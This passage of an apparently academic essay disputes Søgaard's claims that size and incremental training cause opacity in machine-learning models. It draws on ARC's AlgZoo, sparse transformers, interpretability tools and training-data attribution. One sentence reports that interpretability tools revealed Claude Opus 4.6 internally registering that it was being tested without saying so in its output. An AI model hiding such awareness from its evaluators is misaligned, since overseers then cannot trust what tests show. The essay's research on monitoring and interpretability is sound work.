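An earlier incremental method, ID4, discards everything below a question when it replaces that question. Utgoff shows that this can prevent ID4 from ever settling on a tree. Suppose there are three yes-or-no features, the correct output is 1 when an even number of them are "yes", and the eight possible cases come up repeatedly in a fixed order. All three features are equally good as the first question, so small changes in the counts keep causing ID4 to replace it. Kalles and Morris note that ID5, the direct predecessor of ID5R, is not guaranteed to produce the same tree as ID3 either. Søgaard counts ID4 and ID5, but not ID5R, as training-opaque.

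ID5R avoids the problem by rearranging the tree instead of discarding parts of it, and by keeping the training examples in the tree. Ordinary gradient descent keeps no examples in the network.

The relevant property is therefore sensitivity to order, not incrementality itself. Søgaard accepts this when he says that incrementality is sufficient only "in the absence of convergence guarantees". Hatherley, who adopts both of Søgaard's proposed causes, attributes training-opacity to sensitivity to small variations in the training data, such as differences in its order.

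The result of training can also depend on chance even when the order of the data has no effect. Søgaard mentions in a footnote that k-means, a popular clustering method, is training-opaque because of its random start. The method picks a preset number of starting centres at random and assigns each data point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

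Suppose the data are the four corners of a rectangle, at (0, 0), (0, 2), (3, 0) and (3, 2), and the method should find two groups. If the starting centres are the two bottom corners, it separates the left side from the right. If they are the two left corners, it separates the bottom from the top. Both results are stable, although every step uses all four points. Someone who knows the data but not the starting centres cannot explain why the method produced one grouping rather than the other.

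Neural networks also start from random values, and Stein and Raidl include sensitivity to how engineers choose these values among the causes of learning opacity. The random start is therefore another source of training-opacity, and incremental training cannot be the whole explanation. This does not contradict Søgaard's conclusion, which concerns only his five properties.

Søgaard's verdicts on the five properties are as follows.

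| Property | Sufficient for inference-opacity? | Sufficient for training-opacity? | Example that supports the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No | A Naive Bayes model with a million parameters |
| Continuity | No | No | A small Naive Bayes model |
| Nonlinearity | No | No | The decision tree for coloured shapes |
| Instrumentality | No | No | A small decision tree that uses a compound variable |
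| Incrementality | No | Yes, unless the method reaches the same result in any order | A two-parameter network trained on shuffled data |

### What one example can prove

A property is sufficient for opacity only if every model that has it is opaque. A single transparent nonlinear model therefore refutes the claim that nonlinearity is sufficient. The "yes" verdicts are harder to establish, because one opaque large model does not show that all large models are opaque. Mill's method has the same limit. If striking a match lights it in a dry room, it does not follow that striking one always will.

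A large network without activation functions is a counterexample for size. Suppose it has two inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, and one output. It has 1,005,001 parameters. But without activation functions, the whole network simplifies to

y = a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c

A computer can work out a, b and c almost instantly. If they are 2, 1 and 0, the output is twice the first input plus the second, and no one needs to look at the other million numbers.

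Søgaard could reply that this network is not large, because three parameters are enough to compute the same function. He grants that one design may need a million parameters for what another does with a thousand. But if a model's size is the number of parameters in the smallest model that computes the same function, we could no longer find a network's size by counting its parameters. The claim that size causes opacity would also be less informative, because it comes close to saying that a model is hard to explain when there is no short way to describe what it does.

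Even if size were always sufficient to cause inference-opacity, it might not be the only source. Søgaard says he has no proof that size is the only sufficient source, since this would require ruling out every other possible source. His closing statement that inference-opacity "stems from size" is therefore stronger than what he has shown.

Beisbart (2026) mentions that opacity may also arise because researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of machine learning models, a cause that is not among the five properties. If he is right, finding a better way to describe a network could make it less opaque without removing any parameters.

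### Properties that act together

Søgaard's test adds one property at a time, so it cannot detect causes that work only in combination. Similarly, if a safe needs two keys, someone who tries each key alone may wrongly conclude that neither helps open it.

Several authors attribute opacity to a combination of causes. Zerilli writes that nonlinear relationships, extremely large feature spaces and learned parameters "combine" to make neural networks opaque. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* similarly cites high dimensionality, nonlinearity and the partly random way training sets the weights.

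Søgaard replies to this objection that many deep networks do not have all five properties, since some omit nonlinear activation functions and others use parameters with only two possible values. All relevant deep networks are large, instrumental and incremental, but so are other methods, such as online random forests, which people usually consider inference-transparent.

This reply counts against the view that a network needs all five properties to be opaque, but two of them, such as size and nonlinearity, may still have to occur together. Networks without activation functions support that possibility, because they simplify to weighted sums.

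Online random forests are also a problem for Søgaard's own view. He lists them as large, so if they are transparent, size is not sufficient for inference-opacity. He then says that small online random forests are clearly transparent. This shows that instrumentality and incrementality together do not produce inference-opacity, but it does not settle whether large ones are transparent. To be consistent, he has to call the large ones opaque, contrary to the usual opinion he cites.

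His other reply is that he has found no small inference-opaque model in the literature, no matter how instrumental the model or how incremental its training. His "bold empirical hypothesis" is that none exist. If he is right, a model must be large to be inference-opaque. But someone who thinks that opacity requires both size and nonlinearity can accept this too.

A possible exception to the hypothesis is a formula that biologists have used to model populations, the logistic map:

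new x = 4x(1 − x)

Stein and Raidl use the formula to illustrate how small differences can grow. After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.51 becomes about 0.53, and 0.52 becomes about 0.996. A person can check every round with a calculator but may find it hard to explain why 0.52 ends up near 1, except by repeating the calculation. Søgaard defines size as the number of parameters, and the formula has only one, the 4, no matter how many rounds there are. Under that definition, he can't count the length of a ten-round sequence as size.

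Two of the networks described earlier suggest that size and nonlinearity could together make a network hard to explain. The network with a million parameters is easy to explain because it has no nonlinear functions. The "exclusive or" network has them, but it is still easy to explain because it has only nine parameters. Ordinary large networks have both many parameters and nonlinear functions. The complexity results of Barceló and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, since a computer can find the smallest sufficient set of features in polynomial time for linear models, but no polynomial-time method is known for multilayer networks.

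Søgaard grants that the dependencies among a network's parameters add to its complexity. A long film review may have too many words for a person to keep in mind, but a Naive Bayes model gives each word a fixed weight that the person can look up. In a neural network, the effect of one word can depend on all the others, so the word may have no fixed weight.

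## Is size what makes a network's outputs hard to explain?

Søgaard claims that a very large number of parameters is enough to make a network inference-opaque. This would be false if people could explain even one network of that size. He also conjectures that no small model is inference-opaque, which would be false if there were a small network that experts could not explain.

### A million equal weights

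Suppose a factory has a million sensors, each of which reads 1 when it detects a fault and 0 otherwise. A network with a single neuron gives every sensor a weight of 1 and adds up the readings:

y = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, with n = 1,000,000

The output is the number of faults. That sentence explains every output the network can give, so the network is both large and transparent. The earlier million-parameter network without activation functions had only two inputs and simplified to three numbers, so Søgaard could deny that it was really large. The sensor network does not simplify this way, because a weighted sum needs a weight for each input.

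Søgaard could still reply that the network has only one parameter, the number 1, which it uses a million times. Engineers do count shared weights once in some designs. But suppose someone sets each weight to 1 or −1 by tossing a coin. Although the new network has as many weights as the old one and does the same kind of arithmetic, a complete description of it has to list a million signs. If it outputs 37, nobody can explain why without looking up the sign for every sensor that detected a fault. The two networks differ in the length of the shortest description that matches what each one computes.

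This measure has two problems. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can find the shortest description of an arbitrary object, so failing to find a short description, even after a long search, does not show that none exists. A short description can also be useless to a person. A program of a few lines can produce random-looking numbers, and such a program could generate a million signs. It would be a short and complete description of the network, but reading it would not help anyone explain the output 37. A good explanation therefore has to be short, faithful and usable.

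### AlgZoo

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks that are surprisingly hard to explain. The networks have 8 to 1,408 parameters and were trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. In the sequence 3, 8, 5, that is the third position.

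These networks are recurrent, which means that they take in the numbers one at a time and update a list of hidden values h after each:

h_new = max(A·h_old + B·x, 0)

Here x is the latest number, and A and B are grids of weights. After the network processes the last number, a third grid C turns h into one score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer. With two hidden neurons and two numbers, A has 4 weights, B has 2 and C has 4, for a total of 10 parameters.

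ARC wrote down a ten-parameter version that is always right. The rows of A are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and B is (1, −1). For the sequence 3, 5, the hidden values start at (0, 0), and the number 3 changes them to (3, 0). The number 5 then gives (−3 + 5, 3 − 5) = (2, −2), and ReLU turns this into (2, 0). In general, the first neuron computes the second number minus the first, the second neuron computes the reverse, and ReLU sets whichever result is negative to zero. If the first neuron is positive, the second number is larger, so the second-largest number is in the first position.

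The trained network works in much the same way, but its weights are less tidy. It gives a wrong answer about once in 13,000 sequences, because two pairs of coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000.

| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | ARC's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully understood |
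| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | Not fully understood, despite substantial effort |

Under ARC's unusual standard for full understanding, an explanation must let researchers deduce an estimate of the network's accuracy from its parameters, without trying out inputs and counting the errors. One of ARC's two tests of such an estimate is whether it comes closer to the true accuracy than random sampling does with the same amount of computing.

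The stricter test, called surprise accounting, adds up the coincidences that an explanation leaves unexplained, measured in bits. For the ten-parameter network, the signs and rough sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, four comparisons between coefficients for 4 more, and the two near-equalities for about 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, so ARC considers the network fully understood. An explanation that checked a huge number of cases one by one would fail this test, because each check would add to the surprise.

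ARC checked the ten-parameter network case by case, since its inputs fall into only six regions and the network is a weighted sum within each one. In the 432-parameter network, each of the 16 neurons can be on or off after each of the ten numbers, which allows up to about 10⁴⁸ combinations.

The researchers therefore looked for neurons with a recognisable role and found five. One holds approximately the largest of the numbers before the latest one. Another holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. Most of the remaining 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC could not assign them roles or deduce the network's accuracy. ARC would consider a method that did as well as random sampling on this network a major research breakthrough.

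Readers who took up the challenge made some progress. One found a formula that closely fits the values of four neurons. It uses the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the hidden values move along a spiral, with the angle indicating a position in the sequence, and that a smaller correction depends on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. This reader also found that removing almost any neuron greatly reduces the accuracy, so no small part of the network can do the task alone. Neither reader had used these findings to estimate the accuracy in a way that met ARC's standard.

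### Whether 432 parameters is small

ARC's standard is stricter than Søgaard's in that it also requires an explanation to account for the network's errors. An expert could describe the maxima and the spiral to explain, in general, why the network gives its outputs, while admitting that the description is only roughly right. But a rough description may not show whether the network is right 95% or 99% of the time.

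ARC asks for less in another respect, because it does not require anyone to understand the estimate. A computer could correctly deduce the accuracy in millions of steps that no person follows. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as "interpretability".

Failing ARC's test therefore does not by itself make the 432-parameter network inference-opaque. The better evidence is that specialists could not say what most of its neurons do even after working hard on it, since Søgaard's definition depends on what experts can say on inspection. If 432 parameters counts as small, this network is a strong candidate for the small opaque model that Søgaard could not find in the literature.

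Søgaard could defend his conjecture about small models by counting the network as large, since nobody can keep 432 numbers in mind. But a network that adds up 432 sensor readings would then also be large, and it is transparent. Such a low threshold for "large" would therefore produce many more counterexamples to his claim that size is sufficient for opacity.

ARC's researchers also designed a network for the same task by hand, using the roles they had identified. It has 22 hidden neurons and is right 99% of the time. Counted the same way, it has 22 + 484 + 220 = 726 weights, although many may be zero. This network is larger than the trained one but easier to explain, because people built it around quantities they could name.

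A network's size limits how long a complete description of it has to be. At four bytes each, the weights of the 432-parameter network take up 1,728 bytes, less than a page of text. They describe the network completely, but they are not usable as an explanation of its outputs.

### Networks with most weights set to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to train language models that are easier to explain. They trained transformers on Python code, and after each training step they set most of the weights in each matrix to zero, keeping only the largest. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

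Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks to measure how easy the networks are to explain. Each task has two possible answers, such as closing quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest part of the network that still does the task well enough when everything else is frozen at its average value. They compared a sparse network with an ordinary, dense one that predicted code equally well. At the same level of performance on the tasks, the sparse network's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

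The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the place where the closing mark belongs.

Another circuit handles lists inside lists, which need two closing brackets. It tracks how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues inferred that a very long list should dilute this average and lead the network to close too few brackets. The full network made this mistake, and so did dense networks of similar ability. The explanation correctly predicted errors on new inputs, which is good evidence for it.

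The experiments also separated the effect of sparsity from the effect of total size:

- With the total number of parameters fixed, making more of them zero led to smaller circuits but worse predictions.
- With the number of nonzero parameters fixed, making the network wider led to smaller circuits and better predictions.

The wider networks were easier to explain, which is hard to reconcile with the view that size causes inference-opacity. They were larger if all parameters count, and the same size if only nonzero ones do. The same number of connections was spread over more neurons, so each neuron had fewer of them.

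It also shows that the right measure is the length of the shortest faithful account of the relevant part, not the length of a complete description. A complete description has to locate every nonzero weight, and each location takes about 20 bits in a network with a million weights and about 30 in one with a billion. The wider network therefore takes longer to describe in full, even though the way it closes a quotation can be explained more briefly.

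Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones of the same ability, so the most capable models are unlikely ever to be sparse in this way. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and studied them by hand, which took about a day each. They accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, size would still matter indirectly, because only large networks have room for rules that take very long to describe.

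### Single weights and crowded connections

Small circuits explain what a network does in a narrow task, but one weight can have different roles in different tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights across all kinds of text. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the network's predictions changed most, and had a language model propose short rules for those places, such as that the current word is "import" or "from".

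They then tested each rule by switching the weight back on only where the rule applied:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the rule − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 2.00 and removing the weight raises it to 2.10. If the loss is 2.01 with the weight active only where the rule applies, the recovery is 1 − 0.01/0.10 = 0.9. A good rule needs a recovery of at least 0.75, and activating the weight only where the rule doesn't apply should recover at most 0.25. The rule must also apply to at most half of all positions, because a rule that always applied would pass both tests without explaining anything.

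On text that the language model had not seen, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse network reliably passed. Of two networks with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories, the sparse one reached 9.6% and the dense one 1.5%. Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model with about 70 million parameters, reached 0.4%. The pair with the same architecture is the most informative comparison because both networks have the same number of places for weights.

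Even so, most nonzero weights in the best network had no such rule. The rules could refer only to nearby words, so the method may have missed weights with a more abstract role. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also stress that a rule describes when a weight matters but not what it computes.

Dense networks may be harder to read because many connections have to share too little space. Suppose a network has only two numbers to record which of three words it has just received. It could represent the words as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), three directions at equal angles. To test for the first word, a neuron multiplies the stored numbers by 1 and 0 and adds the results. This gives 1 for the first word but −0.5 for each of the other two, even though they are unrelated to the first. With three numbers, the words could be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a test for one word would give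 0 for the other two.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found such effects in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Its parts pass information through a list of 256 numbers, while its vocabulary has 4,096 words and word fragments. They multiplied out the grids of weights to get the direct connections between words, positions, internal features and outputs, which gave about 331 million "virtual" weights.

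The network's strongest direct connection from the fragment "IN" to any output leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. When the network completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, other connections outweigh this one, so it still produces the final "E". Turner and colleagues call such useless or harmful connections interference weights. They are a problem for anyone who tries to understand a network from its largest weights. They also suggest that some networks are hard to explain partly because they are too small for everything they have to represent.

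### Explanation as summary

Nobody can take in an account of billions of parameters, so an explanation of a large network has to be a summary. A summary can be shorter if it is allowed to be less accurate. One can write this trade-off as a cost to minimise:

cost(g) = D(f, g) + λ·L(g)

Here f is the network and g is the explanation. D is the discrepancy between them, for instance how often g's prediction differs from f's output. L is the length of g, and λ is the penalty per unit of length.

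Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide on loans. One rule about income predicts 95% of its decisions, five rules predict 99%, and 1,000 rules predict all of them. Which explanation is best depends on how much accuracy we are willing to give up for a shorter one.

| Explanation | Discrepancy | Cost at λ = 0.02 | Cost at λ = 0.001 | Cost at λ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rule | 0.05 | **0.07** | 0.051 | 0.050001 |
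| 5 rules | 0.01 | 0.11 | **0.015** | 0.010005 |
| 1,000 rules | 0 | 20 | 1 | **0.001** |

The single rule may be enough for a journalist who wants the general idea, but it gives the wrong answer for an applicant whose decision is among the 5% of exceptions. An engineer looking for a rare fault may need all 1,000 rules.

On this view, a network is hard to explain if every explanation short enough for a person to use leaves too high a discrepancy. One sentence reduces the discrepancy to zero for the network that counts faults. For the network with random signs, someone who has learned half of the signs still cannot predict the effect of the other half.

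Deleting the 19 of every 20 parameters that matter least might shorten an explanation, but a network with 100 billion parameters would still have 5 billion, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. To get down to 1,000, engineers would have to delete all but one in every 100 million.

When Turner and colleagues removed the 70% of the tiny transformer's virtual weights that had the least effect on the output, the loss rose by only about 0.01. Removing 85% raised it by just under 0.1, and removing 99% seriously damaged the network. Removing 95% would still leave about 17 million virtual weights, nearly six times the number of parameters in the original network. Nearly half of the weights in a random sample improved the predictions on average, so better ways of choosing which weights to remove may not help much. Turner and colleagues think it is more promising to look for a different set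 of basic units that would need fewer connections to do the same computation.

Gao and colleagues' method for finding circuits also minimises a sum of the task loss and the circuit's size. The loss measures how well the circuit does the task, not how closely it matches the network, so a circuit can score well by doing the task differently from the network.

A later replication, which Turner and colleagues also cite, found this problem in practice. The task was to complete sentences like "When Tom fell, Anna helped ___". The pronoun should match the gender of the first name, but every sentence used for the search had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. For "When Tom fell, Peter helped ___", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full network was right about 81% of the time on sentences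 with two names of the same gender, so it could not simply have been using the second rule. Many of the circuits that the search found got nearly all of these sentences wrong.

The same replication searched for a circuit that would do a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. It found one of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although the network had never learned any such rule. A circuit for choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes. The replication also confirmed that sparse networks usually have smaller circuits than dense ones, but a circuit's size is weak evidence of how hard a network is to explain if the circuit leaves out part of what the network does. Predictions about the full network, like the one about long lists, are a better test.

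### What current tools can explain

Some researchers now think large networks are easier to read than most of the field had believed. The essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, re-examines InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that researchers had long used as a standard example. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata found that later improvements in network design made 99 to 100% of them easy to interpret, with the same network size and training data. Versions that differed in size by a factor of 300 were all broadly readable. In the smaller ones, one neuron might respond to cars in general, while the larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car.

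This is further evidence that the number of parameters does not determine how readable a network is. But Cammarata calls the conclusions a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single concept. The essay also disputes that networks pack unrelated concepts together for lack of space, at least in the image-recognition examples that persuaded many researchers of this. The "utions" connection does not depend on how anyone interprets a neuron, because it links an ordinary word fragment to an output.

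In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons in a language model with 35 billion parameters. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the studied neuron activations for each input, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether these techniques work on models with unpublished designs, but expects at least some of the results to carry over.

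Even with a perfect one-line description of every neuron, someone explaining an output would still have to work out how the neurons combine to produce it. Removing 92.2% of a million activations leaves 78,000, and a different 78,000 may matter for the next input.

Other tools skip the neurons and translate a model's internal state into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together. One turns a list of activations into text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the text alone. The text is a summary, and the reconstruction error measures how much it has lost. But training does not directly reward true or readable text, and a false statement could in principle improve the reconstruction, so the researchers checked important findings by other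 methods. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it used the tool to find cases in which the model's internal state indicated that it was being tested, although its written output did not mention this.

The Jacobian lens, another tool from Anthropic, reads out concepts from a model's middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that an improved version more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. For example, if a model has to work out which country a city is in before naming that country's currency, such a tool might show the country's name. A person would then know what the model had computed at that point, but not how the model had computed it.

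Two leading teams have, for now, turned away from complete explanations. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediately useful work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to break networks into understandable components and describe how these interact, but it now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

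Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating internal activity into text is going well enough for Anthropic to base monitoring systems on it. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Experts can therefore learn a lot about what a large model represents as it produces a particular output. They still cannot explain in general why it gives the outputs it does, so it remains inference-opaque by Søgaard's definition.

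## Why it is hard to say how training produced a network

The film recommender showed that the order of the data can change a perceptron's weights and so make its training opaque. Suppose another perceptron learns in the same way, adding an example to its weights only if it does not yet classify that example correctly, and has two positive examples, (2, 0) and (1, 1). If (2, 0) comes first, the weights become (2, 0), which already classify (1, 1) correctly, so they don't change again. If (1, 1) comes first, the weights become (1, 1) and stay there for the same reason. A new input, (−1, 2), scores −2 with the first pair of weights and 1 with the second, so the first version classifies it as negative and the second as positive. A simpler rule that adds up all the examples gives the weights (3, 1) in either order.

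The order also affects which example matters, as one can see by leaving each of them out.

| Training | Score for (−1, 2) | Score without (2, 0) | Score without (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, (2, 0) first | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Perceptron, (1, 1) first | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Sum of all examples | −1 | 1 | −2 |

Under the summing rule, (2, 0) always contributes −2 to the score and (1, 1) always contributes 1. In the perceptron, whichever example came first has all the influence, and leaving out the other changes nothing. To say which example was responsible under an incremental method, one has to know the order of the examples, unless the method reaches the same result in any order, as ID5R does.

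### Small changes early in training

In practical networks, much smaller differences can change the outcome. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-20, an image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They paused training at a chosen moment, copied the network, and slightly altered the copy's weights. They then finished training both versions on the same batches in the same order, with all other random choices fixed, so any difference at the end came from the alteration.

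Some alterations imitated an extra training step on a random batch, and others pushed the weights in random directions. At the very start of training, altering the weights by 0.01% of their typical starting scale led to a clearly different network, and so did changing a single weight. Only 0.5% of the way through training, the same alterations had much less effect. After the halfway point, only very large alterations, of about 10%, had a measurable effect on the main test.

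Kwok and colleagues compared the finished networks in four ways:

- the distance between their weights
- the loss barrier between them
- the loss barrier after reordering the neurons of one network to match the other
- the difference between their internal representations of the same images.

The loss barrier measures how much worse the loss becomes on a straight path from one set of parameters, θ, to the other, θ′:

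barrier = the maximum, for α between 0 and 1, of L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)

The "exclusive or" network shows why reordering is necessary. Swapping its two hidden neurons, along with their weights, leaves every output correct, but averaging the parameters of the original and swapped versions gives a network with a mean squared error of 1.69. A barrier of higher loss seems to separate the two versions, although they compute the same function in the same way. Putting the neurons back in the same order removes the barrier.

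For the image networks, reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks had learned different functions, though they cannot rule out that a better method of matching neurons would give a different result. The differences grew during training, but not at the exponential rate found in a simple model of an unstable system.

Using a wider, shallower network and raising the learning rate more slowly at the start both made training more stable, but the two together did not remove the sensitivity at the beginning. More training does not always reduce sensitivity. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned saved versions of the language model MultiBERT, the version that had trained longest beforehand was the most sensitive on two of the tasks.

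These experiments kept the order of the data fixed, so they do not directly test the effect of order. But swapping two early batches also changes the weights slightly, so it is likely to lead to a different network too. The finished networks performed about equally well, so small early changes affect which network training produces more than how good it is. Because of this sensitivity, a record of training has to be very exact. If someone repeats a run on hardware that rounds numbers differently, a tiny difference near the start may lead to another network.

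### Three causes in the learning process

Stein and Raidl compare training to complex systems in nature, such as the weather or an animal population. They illustrate sensitivity to initial conditions with the logistic map, new x = 4x(1 − x), where each round is one generation of a population. Two populations that start at 0.51 and 0.52 develop as follows.

| Generation | Start at 0.51 | Start at 0.52 | Difference |
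|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.510 | 0.520 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.099 | 0.074 |
| 6 | 0.357 | 0.918 | 0.561 |
| 8 | 0.302 | 0.842 | 0.540 |
| 10 | 0.530 | 0.996 | 0.465 |

Biologists cannot tell which column describes a real population because they can never measure it exactly, but engineers know a network's starting weights and update rule exactly. Stein and Raidl therefore think that sensitivity causes a different difficulty in machine learning, a lack of what they call pragmatic understanding. This is a researcher's ability to anticipate roughly how training will go without running it, and to steer it towards a desired result.

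The probability distribution from which engineers draw a network's starting weights can affect the outcome of training. In a 2015 experiment by Kaiming He and colleagues, a network learned its task when the weights came from one bell curve and failed when they came from another that differed in a single setting. In an older study by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio, the choice of distribution changed the error on new data by up to 12 percentage points for one activation function. Both studies compared distributions, while Kwok and colleagues provide evidence about the exact values drawn.

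| Cause | Example | What it hinders, according to Stein and Raidl |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to the choice of starting weights | A network that learns with one distribution and not with a similar one | Anticipating and steering the course of training |
| Feedback | Each weight's update depends on all the current weights and affects later updates | Finding a usable theory, so that researchers have to rely on experiments and statistics |
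| Sensitivity to the data and their order | An invisible change to one training image that reversed the predictions for 16 of 30 test images | Anticipating the course of training, and perhaps finding explanations that cover many runs |

Relying on experiments is a handicap because the experiments are often poor. Stein and Raidl cite a 2024 paper by Herrmann and colleagues, who complain that researchers design experiments to favour their own methods, concentrate on performance, and use vaguely defined concepts. Other teams could not reproduce some of the results. Stein and Raidl know of no study that has tested whether explanations of training still hold when the data or their order changes.

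They conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible, since a network without these properties would no longer learn in the same way. The logistic map gives a reason to doubt this. If we write x as sin²θ, each generation doubles the angle θ, because 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ). After ten generations the angle is 1,024 times as large, and so is any error in it. This doubling explains both the course of the population and its sensitivity, so a process can be extremely sensitive and still have a simple explanation. Researchers have found no comparable formula for the weights of realistic networks, but sensitivity alone does not show that they never will.

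### What a complete record leaves unexplained

Søgaard thinks a training history makes a network's origin accessible, so saving the order of the data would be enough to make his two-parameter network transparent. Stein and Raidl expect opacity to remain even after engineers have saved everything. These views are partly compatible, because learning opacity covers more than training-opacity and because someone can have access to a record without understanding it.

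With a complete record, engineers can replay the run, stop at any update, see which batch the network was processing, and calculate why each parameter changed as it did. For the perceptron with two examples, the full explanation is that (2, 0) came first and the resulting weights already gave the right answer for (1, 1).

For a language model, the same kind of record is far too long to read. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) studies the Pythia models, a family of open language models. Training each model took 143,000 updates with 1,024 passages of text per update, or about 146 million passages in all. Like Beisbart's Susan, a person who replays this run cannot say what would have happened if one update had been different.

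Søgaard's definition depends on what experts can say on inspection, so a network with a complete training record may still be training-opaque. The length of the record cannot be the only reason, since even a huge Naive Bayes model has parameters that are easy to explain one at a time. In incremental training, a single parameter can depend on everything that happened earlier in training. Long training is hard to explain because it combines many steps with this dependence, much as large networks may be hard to explain because they combine many parameters with nonlinear functions.

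Engineers can test a passage's effect by leaving it out, running the training again and comparing the results. Doing this for every passage would take 146 million more runs, so researchers look for shortcuts.

### Why early influence estimates were unreliable

The most direct method of training-data attribution is leave-one-out retraining:

influence = loss on the test input without the example − loss with the example

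If the result is positive, the example helped. Influence functions, a method from statistics that needs much less computation, estimate this difference from the slope and curvature of the loss at the end of training. According to *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), the estimates are fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones.

Better approximations would not have solved the whole problem. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small networks on 1,000 examples to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They ranked every example by its influence, then trained again with the data in a different order and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlation was 0.07 for influence functions and 0.05 for leave-one-out retraining, which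 was supposed to be the gold standard. When they changed the starting weights instead, the correlations were 0.01 and 0.04, respectively.

Retraining measures each example's effect directly, so the instability cannot come from a bad approximation. The examples had different effects in different runs, as in the perceptron. The task may have exaggerated the instability, because one easy example among 1,000 probably makes little difference to a network that is right at least 95% of the time, and random variation easily hides small effects.

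Some other methods gave much more stable rankings, with correlations above 0.9 between different orders. But K and Søgaard found that the most stable methods were the worst at detecting harmful examples planted in the data. So stability is not a sign that an estimate is right. They recommend averaging an example's influence over many states of the network. In the perceptron, leaving out (2, 0) raises the score by 3 in one order and doesn't change it in the other, so its average effect is 1.5, which doesn't match its effect in either run.

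An average can also hide what people want to know. *f-INE* (2025) illustrates this with two suspect training examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing, so their average effects are equal. An engineer who can retrain only once should remove the first, but one who can train many times and keep the best network should remove the second.

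Some measures of influence are more stable. *Make Every Example Count* (2023) measured how strongly each training example influences the network's output on that same example, which helps to find mislabelled data. The ranking of examples by this measure changed considerably less when the researchers changed the starting weights, the order of the examples and the batch size together.

### Replaying a run backwards

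Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid the instability by studying one particular training run. They fix the starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice, so the result depends only on which examples are included. Changing the examples then has a definite effect, which they try to predict without retraining.

Each example i gets a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if it counts fully and 0 if engineers leave it out. The predicted output is

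f(all data) + Σ sᵢ(wᵢ − 1)

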